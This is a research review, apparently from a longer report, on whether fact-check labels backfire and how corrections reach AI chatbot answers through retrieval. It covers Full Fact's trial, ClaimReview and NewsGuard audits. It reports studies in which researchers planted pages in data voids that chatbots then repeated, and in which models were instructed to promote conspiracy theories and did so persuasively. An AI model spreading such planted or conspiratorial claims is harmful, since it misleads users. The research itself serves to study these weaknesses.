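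Choosing which sources to name is harder. YouGov's *Trust in Media 2026* (2026) found that net trust in CNN was 85 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, and that the gap for Fox News was just as large in the other direction. An answer that rests on either outlet alone will put off many readers before they consider the evidence. Leaving the source out would be worse, because users couldn't check the answer and the people who did the work would get no credit. A sensible compromise is to begin with the original record, such as a court filing or a dated video, and then name the fact-checker who found it. Developers could test this by giving people the same correction with the evidence first, with the fact-checker's name first, and with no name. They can do less about the chatbot's own name, which its users already know.

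Developers can check a model's verdicts for partisan bias by giving it the same claim twice, changing only the party of the person who made it, and seeing whether the verdict changes. This is a better test than counting how often the model disputes Republican and Democratic claims, since the two sets of claims may not be equally accurate. Nobody can run it cleanly on a human fact-checker, who would remember the first version, but a developer can repeat it on a model with thousands of claims. A developer that instead forced the number of corrections to be equal would have to leave some false claims uncorrected or dispute some true ones.

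## Do warning labels backfire?

A warning label can do harm even when it appears promptly on the right post and comes from a source the reader trusts. Someone who sees a warning on a false post about a vaccine might believe the claim more strongly than before, which is the backfire effect in the strict sense. They might assume that the next post is true because it has no label (the implied truth effect). They might begin to doubt accurate articles about vaccines, or insult the person who posted the claim. People often call all four reactions "backfire", but the causes differ, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

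### Stronger belief in the false claim

The worry that warning labels backfire dates largely from a 2010 study by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. In the study, conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that such weapons had been found there. The usual explanation is motivated reasoning. When a correction challenges a belief that matters to people's politics, they think of arguments against the correction and end up holding the belief more strongly.

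In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2019) looked for backfire in five experiments with more than 10,100 people. They tested 52 issues, including polarized ones where backfire seemed most likely, and did not find it on any of them. According to the psychology blog Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly improved the beliefs of liberals on 85% of the issues, of moderates on 96% and of conservatives on 83%, and made no detectable difference on the rest. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) note in *The Implied Truth Effect* that other researchers, including Nyhan, also failed to find the effect in later studies.

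Wood and Porter corrected politicians' statements rather than labeling posts. The best evidence on labels comes from Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*. They combined 21 experiments in which 14,133 people saw either no labels or labels on most of the false posts. The labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. Among the people who most distrusted fact-checkers, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%. Labels therefore had roughly half the effect on belief in this group, but they did not backfire on average. A few individuals may still become more convinced of a false headline when they see a label.

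### Unlabeled posts that seem true

A missing label is ambiguous, because fact-checkers may have found the post accurate or may never have looked at it. Pennycook and colleagues used Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to show that a perfectly rational reader would find unlabeled headlines more credible once others carry warnings. In a simplified version of their model, the reader gives a headline a probability p of being true and believes that fact-checkers examine a share q of all headlines, make no mistakes and label only the false ones. The probability that an unlabeled headline is true is then

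p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − q))

If p is 0.5 and the reader thinks fact-checkers examine half of all headlines, the probability that an unlabeled headline is true rises to 0.67. If the reader thinks they examine only 3%, it rises to 0.51. So the size of the effect depends on what share of headlines readers think fact-checkers examine. If fact-checkers also label the headlines they have confirmed, a missing label means only that nobody has checked the headline, and the probability returns to 0.5.

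In their first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw six of the 12 false headlines with the warning Facebook used at the time, "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. The average rose to 0.229 for false headlines without a warning, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. This increase, the implied truth effect, was about a third as large as the effect of the warning itself. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing warning meant, 21.5% said that someone had checked and verified the headline. The experiment again showed no sign of strict backfire, since warnings worked about twice as well on headlines that suited a participant's own politics.

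If these effects stayed the same size however many posts had labels, labeling would increase average belief in false headlines whenever fewer than about a fifth of them carried a warning (0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.033) = 0.21). Many platforms probably fall below that level. But under the formula, the implied truth effect shrinks along with coverage as long as readers realise how low coverage is, so the risk of backfire is greatest when a platform checks few posts but readers think it checks many.

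In a second experiment, with 1,568 people who shared political content online, researchers put a red "FALSE" stamp on three-quarters of the false headlines. Participants were willing to share 29.8% of false headlines when there were no stamps. With stamps, they were willing to share 16.1% of the stamped headlines but 36.2% of the unstamped false ones. That increase is larger than in the first experiment, but the researchers had told participants that Snopes, a fact-checking site, had checked 75% of the headlines, so a missing stamp was much better evidence of truth than a missing label is on a real platform. When the researchers also stamped "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true headlines, the implied truth effect disappeared and even reversed slightly, as the model predicts. However, confirming true claims would leave fact-checkers less time to check false ones.

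### Doubt about true information

Warnings may also make people suspicious of everything, including true posts. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested this with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Each participant in the treatment groups saw two mock Facebook posts containing fact-checks, tips for spotting false news, or news coverage of misinformation. Everyone then rated several true and false claims.

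In the United States, most of the treatments lowered belief in false claims, but most also lowered belief in true ones. Only fact-checks improved people's ability to tell the two apart. Fact-checks that emphasised who had made the false claim lowered accuracy ratings by 0.35 points for false claims and 0.11 for true ones. Those that emphasised the claim itself lowered ratings by 0.37 points for false claims but did not significantly lower them for true ones. In Poland, the fact-checks that emphasised the claim were the ones that made people doubt true information, so emphasis probably doesn't explain the difference between the two American results. None of the effects was significant in Hong Kong.

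Hoes and colleagues argue that even a slight increase in general suspicion could outweigh the benefit, because most of what people read is accurate. Their less favourable American result suggests that the harm would exceed the benefit if fewer than roughly 23% of the claims a person read were false (0.106 ÷ (0.106 + 0.352)), assuming the changes applied equally to all claims. Most people's feeds probably contain less falsehood than that. However, when the researchers surveyed the American participants again a week later, both the added suspicion and the improvement on false claims had gone. The experiment can't show whether suspicion builds up in people who see such warnings every day.

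Warnings reduce trust in true information more directly when they are attached to it. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-generated images, cites research by Hameleers and Marquart in which maliciously assigned misinformation labels made authentic content less credible. This harm comes from wrong verdicts rather than from labeling itself.

### Anger at the person corrected

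In *Community Fact-Checks Trigger Moral Outrage in Replies to Misleading Posts*, Chuai, Lenzini and colleagues (2024) examined 2,225,260 replies to 1,841 posts on X that had received community notes. They tested whether the emotions in replies jumped when a note appeared. Anger rose by 13.2%, disgust by 4.7% and moral outrage, a mixture of the two, by 16.0%. The increases were larger for political posts.

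The researchers' explanation is that readers see spreading falsehoods as a breach of a social norm, and a note alerts them to the breach. Some replies may instead have come from supporters of the person who posted, angry at the note, but the researchers' manual checks suggest that most replies were about the post or the person who wrote it. The percentages are relative increases, so they don't show how many replies were abusive. The anger may not all be harmful, since it might deter people from posting falsehoods.

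Later evidence gives little sign that warning labels backfire. In their study of 19,854 accounts, which posted no less after a correction, Chuai and colleagues found that users whose corrections had drawn growing outrage did not change their posting significantly more or less than the others. Among users with the most misleading records, the clearest increase was in misleading posts that were neither political nor highly toxic, which rose by 11.9%. This pattern does not suggest an angry reaction. These users may have moved to subjects that note writers watch less closely, though the researchers could not establish this.

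### When a label appears and how long its effect lasts

Most platforms show a label together with the post, but individual readers may learn more if they see the claim first. In a 2021 experiment by Nadia Brashier and colleagues, people later judged headlines more accurately if the verdict had appeared just after they read the headline, rather than during or before reading. A verdict that arrives afterwards may work like the answer to a quiz question, which people remember better if they guessed first. Early notes still prevent more sharing, however.

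The benefit to that reader fades quickly. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (Chae, Groeling and Song, 2026) describes two experiments in which 6,983 people answered questions again some time after reading a fact-check. Their beliefs improved at once, but most of the improvement faded within two weeks. In the second experiment, some participants received reminders to consider whether claims were accurate, without seeing the full fact-check again. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Extend the power of a fact check with accuracy prompts* reports that the claims concerned Donald Trump's supposed plan to cut Medicare and Kamala Harris's supposed wish to defund the police. The fact-checks' effects weakened after five to seven days, but people who received reminders were more likely to retain the correction for up to two weeks.

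A reminder can help even if it leaves out the facts, which suggests that people had not completely forgotten the correction. Yonsei Comm SSK's *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (2026), a summary from the research group of one of the study's authors, says the problem is less that people forget a correction than that it stops being "top of mind".

Other studies are somewhat more encouraging about how long corrections last. *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation* (Coppock, Gross and colleagues, 2022) reports eight such experiments from the last two months of the 2020 American election campaign. Improvements in factual beliefs faded but did not disappear, while effects on political attitudes were minuscule. *Sustaining exposure to fact checks* describes a study in South Africa that encouraged people to read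 or listen to fact-checks on WhatsApp every two weeks for six months. Participants absorbed much of the content and became better at recognising new falsehoods. The improvement was larger when the researchers paid people for their attention, which few platforms would do. Repeated fact-checks therefore seem to do more than a single label can.

### Fact-checks written by AI models

An experiment with ChatGPT 3.5, first reported in 2023, raised the possibility that AI fact-checks could make readers worse at telling true headlines from false ones. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna and colleagues showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw no fact-checks, some saw human ones, and others either saw ChatGPT's or could choose whether to see them.

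The researchers measured how much more often people believed true headlines than false ones. Human fact-checks widened that gap by 18 percentage points, while compulsory ChatGPT fact-checks narrowed it by 4.5, a change that could be due to chance. The advantage of human fact-checks came almost entirely from greater belief in true headlines, which ChatGPT could rarely confirm. Of the 20 true headlines, it called three true and four false, and was unsure about 13, often because it had no information about the event. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses the data, counts "unsure" as a wrong answer and puts the model's accuracy at 52%, little better than guessing.

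Belief fell by 12.75 points for the four true headlines that ChatGPT labeled false, and rose by 9.12 points for the false headlines it labeled uncertain. Neither result is backfire in the strict sense. In the first case, people followed a wrong verdict. In the second, the uncertain label may have made an implausible story seem possible, but there were only two such headlines, so their particular content could explain the result.

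The closest later test is *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), which used GPT-5.1 with web search. In two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines, discussed each with a chatbot and rated them again on the same five-point scale. The researchers set up one chatbot to lean left and one to lean right. Participants used both in the first experiment and chose one in the second. The chatbots' verdicts were correct 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the chatbot and the type of headline.

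| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, first experiment | Change in trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

People still followed wrong verdicts, as in the older study. But when the chatbot was unsure, trust in false headlines fell, whereas in 2023 it had risen. For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered trust about as much as a correct one raised it, so the net effect depends mainly on how often the model is right. By the first experiment's figures, a model that judged 85% of true headlines correctly and 15% wrongly would raise average trust in them by about 0.65 points (0.85 × 0.93 − 0.15 × 0.96). A model that was right about 15% and wrong about 20%, like ChatGPT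 3.5, would lower it by 0.05, even without counting its many unsure answers. The disappointing 2023 result was therefore probably due more to that model's inability to confirm recent news than to any general reaction to AI.

The newer study is not a strict replication. It had no control group that rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot in between, so some of the change may come from answering the same question again. The conditions also favoured the chatbots. The false headlines came from fact-checkers' websites, and the researchers had told the chatbots to cite fact-checkers where possible, so the chatbots could often find an existing verdict. The results therefore provide little evidence about rumours that nobody has checked. The broader finding is still supported by the experiment by Renault and colleagues with 2025 models, in which AI fact-checks helped about as much as professional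 ones usually do.

Models can also persuade people of false claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) instructed several leading models to argue against conspiracy theories or promote them. The models could do both, and participants reported more trust in AI after the misleading conversations than after the accurate ones. Later corrections reversed the increase in conspiracy belief. People seem much more likely to accept a chatbot's errors than to react against its corrections.

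### Warnings on chatbot answers

Developers should therefore worry least about strict backfire. In the experiments by He and colleagues, participants' average trust moved towards the chatbot's verdict even when its politics differed from theirs.

However, warnings can make people doubt a chatbot's correct answers. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of a model's output made people rely on it less when it was wrong, but also reject more of its correct answers. In the paper's own experiment, 5,151 people saw right or wrong answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine, some with indicators of the model's confidence or its sources. The indicators had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy the chatbot seemed, and these effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct.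 Participants were skeptical of medical answers regardless of the indicator.

A chatbot that warns only about some answers could also make the rest seem verified. The reasoning behind the implied truth effect applies here, perhaps more strongly, because users know that one company produces every answer and may assume it has checked them all. Two remarks suggest that people may reason this way. One of eight people whom Warren and colleagues interviewed took high confidence to mean that the system had already "double-checked". In *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), a study of software that highlights fallacies in text, a participant said that highlights might make people think everything else was fine. These remarks don't test the effect, but a developer could do so by showing people the same unmarked false answer, with warnings on neighbouring answers for only half the participants. It could also test the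 remedy that worked for headlines, which is to mark the answers that someone has confirmed.

Putting a disclaimer on every answer avoids the contrast between marked and unmarked answers, but people may stop noticing the disclaimer. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested permanent banners with 2,610 people who discussed a personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. A banner saying "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong reduced trust in it, but users remained just as convinced they were in the right and no more willing to repair the relationship.

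These results don't prove that people ignored the plain banner, since most of them presumably already knew they were talking to an AI. Ibrahim and colleagues did not test the familiar warning that a chatbot can make mistakes, and they raise its effect as an open question. Each participant had only one conversation, so the experiment couldn't measure whether people lose interest in a banner over months of use. The result for the stronger banner is more troubling. People noticed the warning and trusted the chatbot less, but the chatbot still influenced them, so a developer who measured only trust would have concluded that the banner worked.

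A correction in a private conversation is unlikely to provoke public anger, because there is no audience to join in. A correction could provoke it when someone asks Grok to check another user's post and Grok labels the post false in the thread. Chuai and colleagues studied replies from the first months of community notes, before Grok existed. X could repeat their comparison with replies written before and after Grok's correction.

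## Corrections a model looks up when it answers

Retrieval can bring a fact-check into a chatbot's answers even if the fact-checker and the developer have no agreement. But the fact-check has to pass several steps before it affects an answer, and it can fail at any of them.

### From question to answer

Suppose a driver asks a chatbot whether the bridge in the 2021 flood clip is under water now, and a fact-check of the clip is already online. The model may answer without searching, and then the article makes no difference. If it searches, whether it finds the article depends on the query it writes. "Bridge flood today" will mostly bring up weather reports and recent posts, while a query that includes the name of the bridge and the words "old video" has a better chance of finding the fact-check.

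The search engine then ranks the pages it has indexed. The fact-check may rank below a dozen pages that repeat the rumour, or be missing because its publisher blocks AI companies. The American fact-checking site Snopes had restricted most AI chatbots from copying its content, its chief executive said in an announcement by NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims.

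Software next selects passages from the top pages for the model to read, and it can pick the wrong ones. *Google Search is vandalising the internet*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes a similar mistake in ordinary search results. Full Fact had examined how many people attended a "Unite the Kingdom" march. Google's description of the article used words from deep within the page that made it seem the march was about the Iraq war and over a million people had attended. A model that received only those words could cite the fact-check as support for a false claim. Even with the right passage, the model may give more weight to other pages.

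These steps can be reduced to three:

chance of a corrected answer = chance a check exists × chance the model retrieves it × chance the model uses it

Each chance applies only to cases that got through the previous step, so the chances multiply. Suppose, using invented figures, that a check exists for 50% of the false claims people ask about, that the model retrieves it 60% of the time, and that it uses what it retrieves 80% of the time. The share of questions that get a corrected answer is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24. Out of 1,000 questions, 500 concern claims that nobody has checked. The model fails to retrieve the check for 200, retrieves it but doesn't use it for 60, and gives a corrected answer to 240. Perfect use would add 60 corrected answers and perfect retrieval would add 160, but no improvement to the chatbot could raise the total above 500.

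The other 760 answers won't all be wrong, because the chatbot can also find the truth in a news report, an official record or its training data. The formula measures only what fact-checks contribute, so the chatbot's overall accuracy will be higher.

### ClaimReview and Google's retreat from it

Since 2015, fact-checkers have been able to label their articles for software with ClaimReview, a short piece of code that a publisher adds to a web page. It has fields for the claim (claimReviewed) and the verdict (reviewRating). Readers don't see the code, but a search engine can use it to identify the page as a fact-check without interpreting the prose. Poynter (2025) reports that publishers have tagged more than 250,000 fact-checks this way.

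Google used the code to show the claim, the verdict and the fact-checker's name in its search results. According to Full Fact's *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025), people in the EU saw these results over 120 million times in six months of 2024. On 12 June 2025, Google (2025) announced it would stop displaying them, along with special results for six other kinds of data, such as vehicle listings and estimated salaries. It said these displays were not commonly used and no longer provided "significant additional value for users".

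Fact-checkers complained that Google had not consulted them. Full Fact, which Google's charitable arm had funded from 2019 to 2025, feared that its articles would become "just another result". Google told Poynter that the change was a "minor cleanup" with no effect on rankings or on traffic to the pages. Both sides could be right, because someone who read "False" in the search results had no need to click. Traffic could therefore stay the same while fewer people saw the verdict.

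The change probably did little direct harm to chatbots, since Google altered the display and not the ranking. Google still maintains a searchable collection of tagged fact-checks, which other companies' software can query through the *Fact Check Tools API*. A developer could therefore have a chatbot look up a claim there before searching the open web. The developer would still have to decide which publishers to trust, because Google lets any publisher add the code to an article.

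Indicator, quoted in beSpacific's *Google Ends Support For ClaimReview*, suggested that AI search had made Google's decision inevitable, because Google no longer needs data sorted into ClaimReview's fields. Language models can read an article well without the fields, but the fields still help with claim matching because they state exactly which claim the fact-checker examined. The long-term risk is that fact-checkers will stop adding the code now that it brings them less visibility. Bill Adair of Duke University, who has promoted ClaimReview for years, urges them to continue in the hope that AI search will use it.

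### Full Fact's before-and-after trial

In February 2026, Full Fact began testing whether its articles changed chatbots' answers. Shortly before publishing each fact-check, reporters wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask about the claim. They put it to ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and several Gemini models, drawn from 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro. They asked again after publication, using the first answers as a baseline.

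Full Fact identified 39 major errors in the first five months, listing 33 from before publication and six from after. Five of those six are earlier errors that persisted, so the list covers 34 different errors. Many entries involve more than one model. Counting each model separately, the 33 entries from before publication include 60 wrong answers: 23 from Grok, 11 from Gemini 2.5 Flash, ten from Gemini 2.5 Pro, nine from ChatGPT and seven from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

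Pictures and videos account for 27 of the 33 entries from before publication. Three models treated a fake picture of a damaged window on a Ryanair plane as real. Grok identified a video of a fire in Glasgow as an Iranian missile strike on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT also placed the fire in Tel Aviv, and gave an Israeli news outlet, a street name and a date in October 2024 as evidence.

Many errors disappeared after Full Fact published its articles. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture later answered correctly, as did those that had mistaken a Green Party campaign video for an election celebration. Grok had accepted an AI-generated picture of burning Jewish charity ambulances as real, and a Gemini model had repeated a false story about a confrontation in the House of Commons. Grok and a Gemini model later debunked both claims and cited Full Fact's articles.

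Full Fact had debunked an AI-generated image of Earth that was supposedly from the Artemis II moon mission. Grok and one Gemini model used the fact-check to answer correctly, but two other Gemini models still called the image real. The fact-check was online for all four, so the two that failed must have either not retrieved it or not used it properly. Full Fact's account does not include the models' searches, which would show which of these happened.

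When asked whether the British prime minister had banned Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, from the UK, Grok correctly said no but attributed an invented quotation to Mamdani. After Full Fact published its article, Grok dropped the quotation but wrongly denied that Mamdani was the mayor. Retrieval had fixed the part of the answer that the article covered, and the new error seems to come from outdated training data.

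### The companies' objections and the limits of the design

Google objected that Full Fact had used "out-of-date Gemini models through a developer channel" that most people don't use. It retested the claims on the Gemini website and reported that Gemini's answers consistently debunked them. Google was partly right about the models' age, since two of the three were from an older generation. But Gemini 3.1 Pro belonged to what was then Google's newest generation, and it made two of the five persistent errors. Google also ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact-checks were already online. The retest suggests that corrections reach Gemini's ordinary users, but it isn't evidence that those users would have received correct answers before the fact-checks were published.

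OpenAI also objected to the use of developer access, and added that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. The objection about links is stronger, because 27 of the 33 entries involve pictures or videos, and a model that cannot open a link has to rely on the surrounding text. When asked about an AI-generated image of a rally in Wigan, Gemini 3.1 Pro said it showed the back of a bus and ChatGPT said it showed a car boot sale. Neither answer resembles a misreading of a crowd scene, which suggests that the models had not seen the image. The trial may exaggerate how badly these models judge pictures they can see. It still reveals a fault, since people do paste links into chatbots, and a model that cannot see a picture should not describe it. X did not comment on Grok's errors.

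Full Fact did not report how many questions it asked, so readers can't use the 39 errors to calculate an error rate or rank the models. Grok's 23 wrong answers might come from the same number of questions as ChatGPT's nine, or from many more.

Only six of the original 60 wrong answers persisted, but the fact-checks may not have corrected all of the other 90%, and Full Fact does not claim that they did. Some of those answers could have become vague instead of correct, and some would have changed by chance. If a model answered a type of question wrongly half the time at random, half of its errors would disappear on a second attempt without any new information. Other fact-checkers and news organisations may also have published corrections in the same few days. Citations of Full Fact's articles are better evidence that the articles helped, but the trial had no comparison group to show how often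 the answers would have improved without them.

A stronger version of this test would ask each model each question many times, before and after the article is published. After publication, half of the attempts would exclude Full Fact's website from the search. The difference between the two halves would measure the article's effect, and any improvement in the half that excluded the site would reflect other sources.

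An earlier study, *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025), partly answers the complaint about developer access, because it found that ordinary users' chatbots often retrieve fact-checks when they search. The researchers put 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked to the ordinary web versions of four chatbots, with search switched on. They reworded the claims so that the chatbots could not find the articles just by matching the text. About 89% of chats with GPT-4o and GPT-5 cited at least one fact-checking site, compared with 80% for Perplexity and 63% for the Chinese chatbot Qwen. However, the cited fact-check may not have been about the right claim, and 14% to 15% of the GPT chats also cited a disinformation site.

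### When the right fact-check always exists

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested only claims that PolitiFact had already checked, which removed any uncertainty about whether a fact-check existed. They gave thousands of these claims to 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and compared all 15 on the same 6,137. Each model had to predict which of PolitiFact's six ratings the claim had received, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer that it lacked enough information.

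The researchers measured performance with macro F1, a score from 0 to 1. For each of the six ratings, it combines how often the model was right when it gave that rating with how often claims that deserved the rating received it. It then averages the six results. Random guessing would score about 0.16.

Most models scored between 0.1 and 0.3 from memory. Models trained to reason at length before answering scored only 0.06 higher on average. The models were then given curated context. For each claim, software searched an index of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles and supplied the closest few. The table shows macro F1 for three models with six summaries per claim.

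| Model | Memory only | Web search | Curated summaries | Web search and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Web search greatly helped OpenAI's models but did not help Google's. Gemini's answers almost never contained a link, so search may not have given it anything useful. GPT-4o mini did worse with both web search and summaries than with summaries alone, which suggests that extra pages can distract a smaller model from a good source.

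The study also gives rough values for the other two steps, finding the correction and using it. GPT-4o with web search linked to the exact PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers, whereas the curated index placed the right summary among the top six for 98% of claims. With those summaries, GPT-4o chose the right rating 86% of the time. If it was never right without the matching summary, it used the summary correctly in about 88% of cases (0.86 ÷ 0.98). With web search, retrieval was therefore the weaker step, although a missing link to PolitiFact doesn't prove that the model found nothing. GPT-4o with web search was right 77% of the time, so it must often have reached the right rating without linking to the article.

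Every claim in the test had an entry in the index, the search used PolitiFact's own wording, and each summary ended with the verdict, so a model could succeed by finding the matching entry and copying its rating, without weighing any evidence. The test is a fair measure of whether corrections reach answers, but not of whether a model can check facts. The researchers did not test breaking news, and the models date from early 2025 or before.

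Newer models with ordinary search may need less help. *Althea* (2026) compares several tools on ten claims. ChatGPT with GPT-5 judged all ten correctly, Google's AI Mode missed one, and Perplexity and the ordinary Google results missed two each. Ten claims are too few to rank the tools, but the results make it unlikely that GPT-4o's scores describe the chatbots people use now.

### Propaganda and partisan news in search results

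A larger test of current chatbots was also fairly encouraging. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China or Iran, or by groups aligned with them. They wrote two questions about each, one asking neutrally whether the event had happened and the other assuming that it had, as in "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" Researchers put all 30 questions to six popular chatbots with web access.

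The chatbots debunked the false narratives about three-quarters of the time. NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it began by rejecting the falsehood, analysed the premise or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion, so the remaining quarter includes muddled answers as well as complete failures. Meta AI, for example, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine Le Point and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. Google objected that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and that few people ask such questions.

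NPR also found that chatbots challenged falsehoods more often than the first page of results from a traditional search engine did. The AI summaries above search results challenged them least often. Companies can evidently get very different results from the same web, depending on how their software selects and combines pages.

These results look much better than Full Fact's, but the two tests were different. NPR used written claims, some circulating since December 2025, and collected the answers in July, so others had often had time to publish a rebuttal. Full Fact asked mostly about pictures, and deliberately did so before its own rebuttal existed.

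Chatbots are worse at recognising who is behind a source. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes at length from a September 2026 POLITICO Magazine article in which two NewsGuard analysts described an audit of seven chatbots. The analysts asked the chatbots about candidates and issues recently covered by 12 partisan websites posing as independent local news. The chatbots cited at least one of these sites in 48.2% of 168 answers, and the rate ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT. Only one answer mentioned that a site was partisan.

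The analysts based their questions on the sites' own coverage, so the 48.2% does not apply to election questions in general. Citing a partisan site also doesn't make an answer false. The chatbots cited left-leaning sites three times as often as right-leaning ones, but the left-leaning sites also published far more. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) points out that NewsGuard sells a product that addresses the problem it found. But other journalists have found similar problems. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reported that ChatGPT picked up imitation local news sites that Google's products avoided promoting. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes Washington Post tests in which ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief, an AI-built site that one man controls, in 22% of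 answers about the election, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%.

Such sites have the most influence on topics with few other sources. For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) chose 56 topics with few reliable pages and published one page of their own about each. Their material appeared in 31% of the answers from three chatbots, and in 42% when they used websites that search engines could find more easily. When a chatbot cited or used the planted material, it included a warning only 27% of the time. Asking a skeptical question gave users little protection. Fact-checkers can use the same weakness to correct errors, because a single accurate page may be enough to change the answers about an obscure rumour.

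### Three ways to improve retrieval

A developer could rank fact-checks higher among search results. Similarly, Full Fact (2026) has proposed requiring large online services to make high-quality information more prominent during elections and crises. The developer could instead build a separate index of checked claims for the model to consult before it searches the web. NewsGuard already sells a chatbot that works similarly for $6 a month. It draws only on 12,000 news and information sites that NewsGuard considers reliable and on the company's catalogue of 64,000 instances of false claims.

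A third approach leaves the answer unchanged and shows users how reliable its sources are. NewsGuard (2026) announced in May that its browser extension would display its scores, from 0 to 100, beside the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. The Russian state news agency TASS, for example, gets 15 and a warning to "proceed with maximum caution". The extension costs $4.95 a month, so only subscribers see the ratings. OpenAI and Google have not built them into their chatbots.

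The next table applies the chain to each design. The figures are illustrative, except for the index's retrieval and use rates, which come from the favourable conditions of the study by DeVerna and colleagues.

| Design | Check exists | Model retrieves it | Model uses it | Corrected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 50% | 60% | 80% | 24% |
| Fact-checks ranked higher | 50% | 80% | 80% | 32% |
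| Separate index | 50% | 98% | 88% | 43% |
| Source ratings | 50% | 60% | 80% | 24% |

Source ratings don't change the answer, so their value depends on what users do with them. They also don't show when an answer drawn from good sources is wrong. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that NewsGuard considered nearly 99% of the sources cited in the PolitiFact tests generally credible, yet GPT-4o with web search chose the wrong rating, or none, for 23% of claims.

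The designs differ more when nobody has checked a claim. On 20 October 2026, a fake video accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that almost 24 hours later, Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI Overview were repeating the false accusation. Before a rebuttal existed, better ranking might at most have brought up fact-checks of a similar false accusation that the same Russia-linked group made against another politician in 2024. Those would have been useful background, but not evidence about the new video.

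A separate index has an advantage here, because when a search finds no match, the developer knows that the claim may be unchecked. But this works only if the software can return no match. The index in the PolitiFact study always returned the closest summaries, even if none concerned the claim, and the models were poor at recognising when they lacked the right one. Source ratings could have warned users if the answers had cited only disreputable sites. But AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the accusation, so good ratings for those pages would have made a false answer look more reliable.

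A revised verdict causes different problems. Suppose the fact-checker who dated the bridge clip to 2021 discovers that the supposed older upload had the wrong date, and that the flood is happening now. If a search engine ranks fact-checks higher, the old verdict will stay prominent until the engine rereads the page, and other websites may keep repeating it. The fact-checker's website would keep any high rating throughout, since the rating describes the publisher rather than the article.

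With an index, the fact-checker can change every later answer that relies on an entry by correcting that entry once. Google's system lets publishers edit or delete their entries, but changes take time to appear. Until they do, an index that retrieves the right entry 98% of the time will supply the outdated verdict just as reliably. Each entry therefore needs a date and a record of revisions, and the developer should check for changes often, particularly during emergencies.

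The index is the best of the three designs for claims that someone has checked, provided the developer falls back on ordinary search when the index has no match. But even a quick update won't help the driver who asked an hour earlier and is now heading for the bridge. The developer could tell users who have accounts about the change, much as Meta notifies people who have shared a false post, but only if it had recorded which fact-checks each answer relied on.

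## When a model should decline to answer

Looking up fact-checks doesn't help with a claim that nobody has checked. The model can refuse to answer, but that is only one of several options.

### Four responses to a disputed claim

Suppose someone had asked a chatbot in January 2025 where in New Orleans the second attack took place. The question assumes there was a second attack. The chatbot could have responded in four ways.

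| Response | Possible answer | Closest platform measure |
|---|---|---|
| Full refusal | "I can't help with questions about attacks." | Removing the post |
| No verdict, but sources | "I can't confirm a second attack. The police post updates here." | A label that links to more information |
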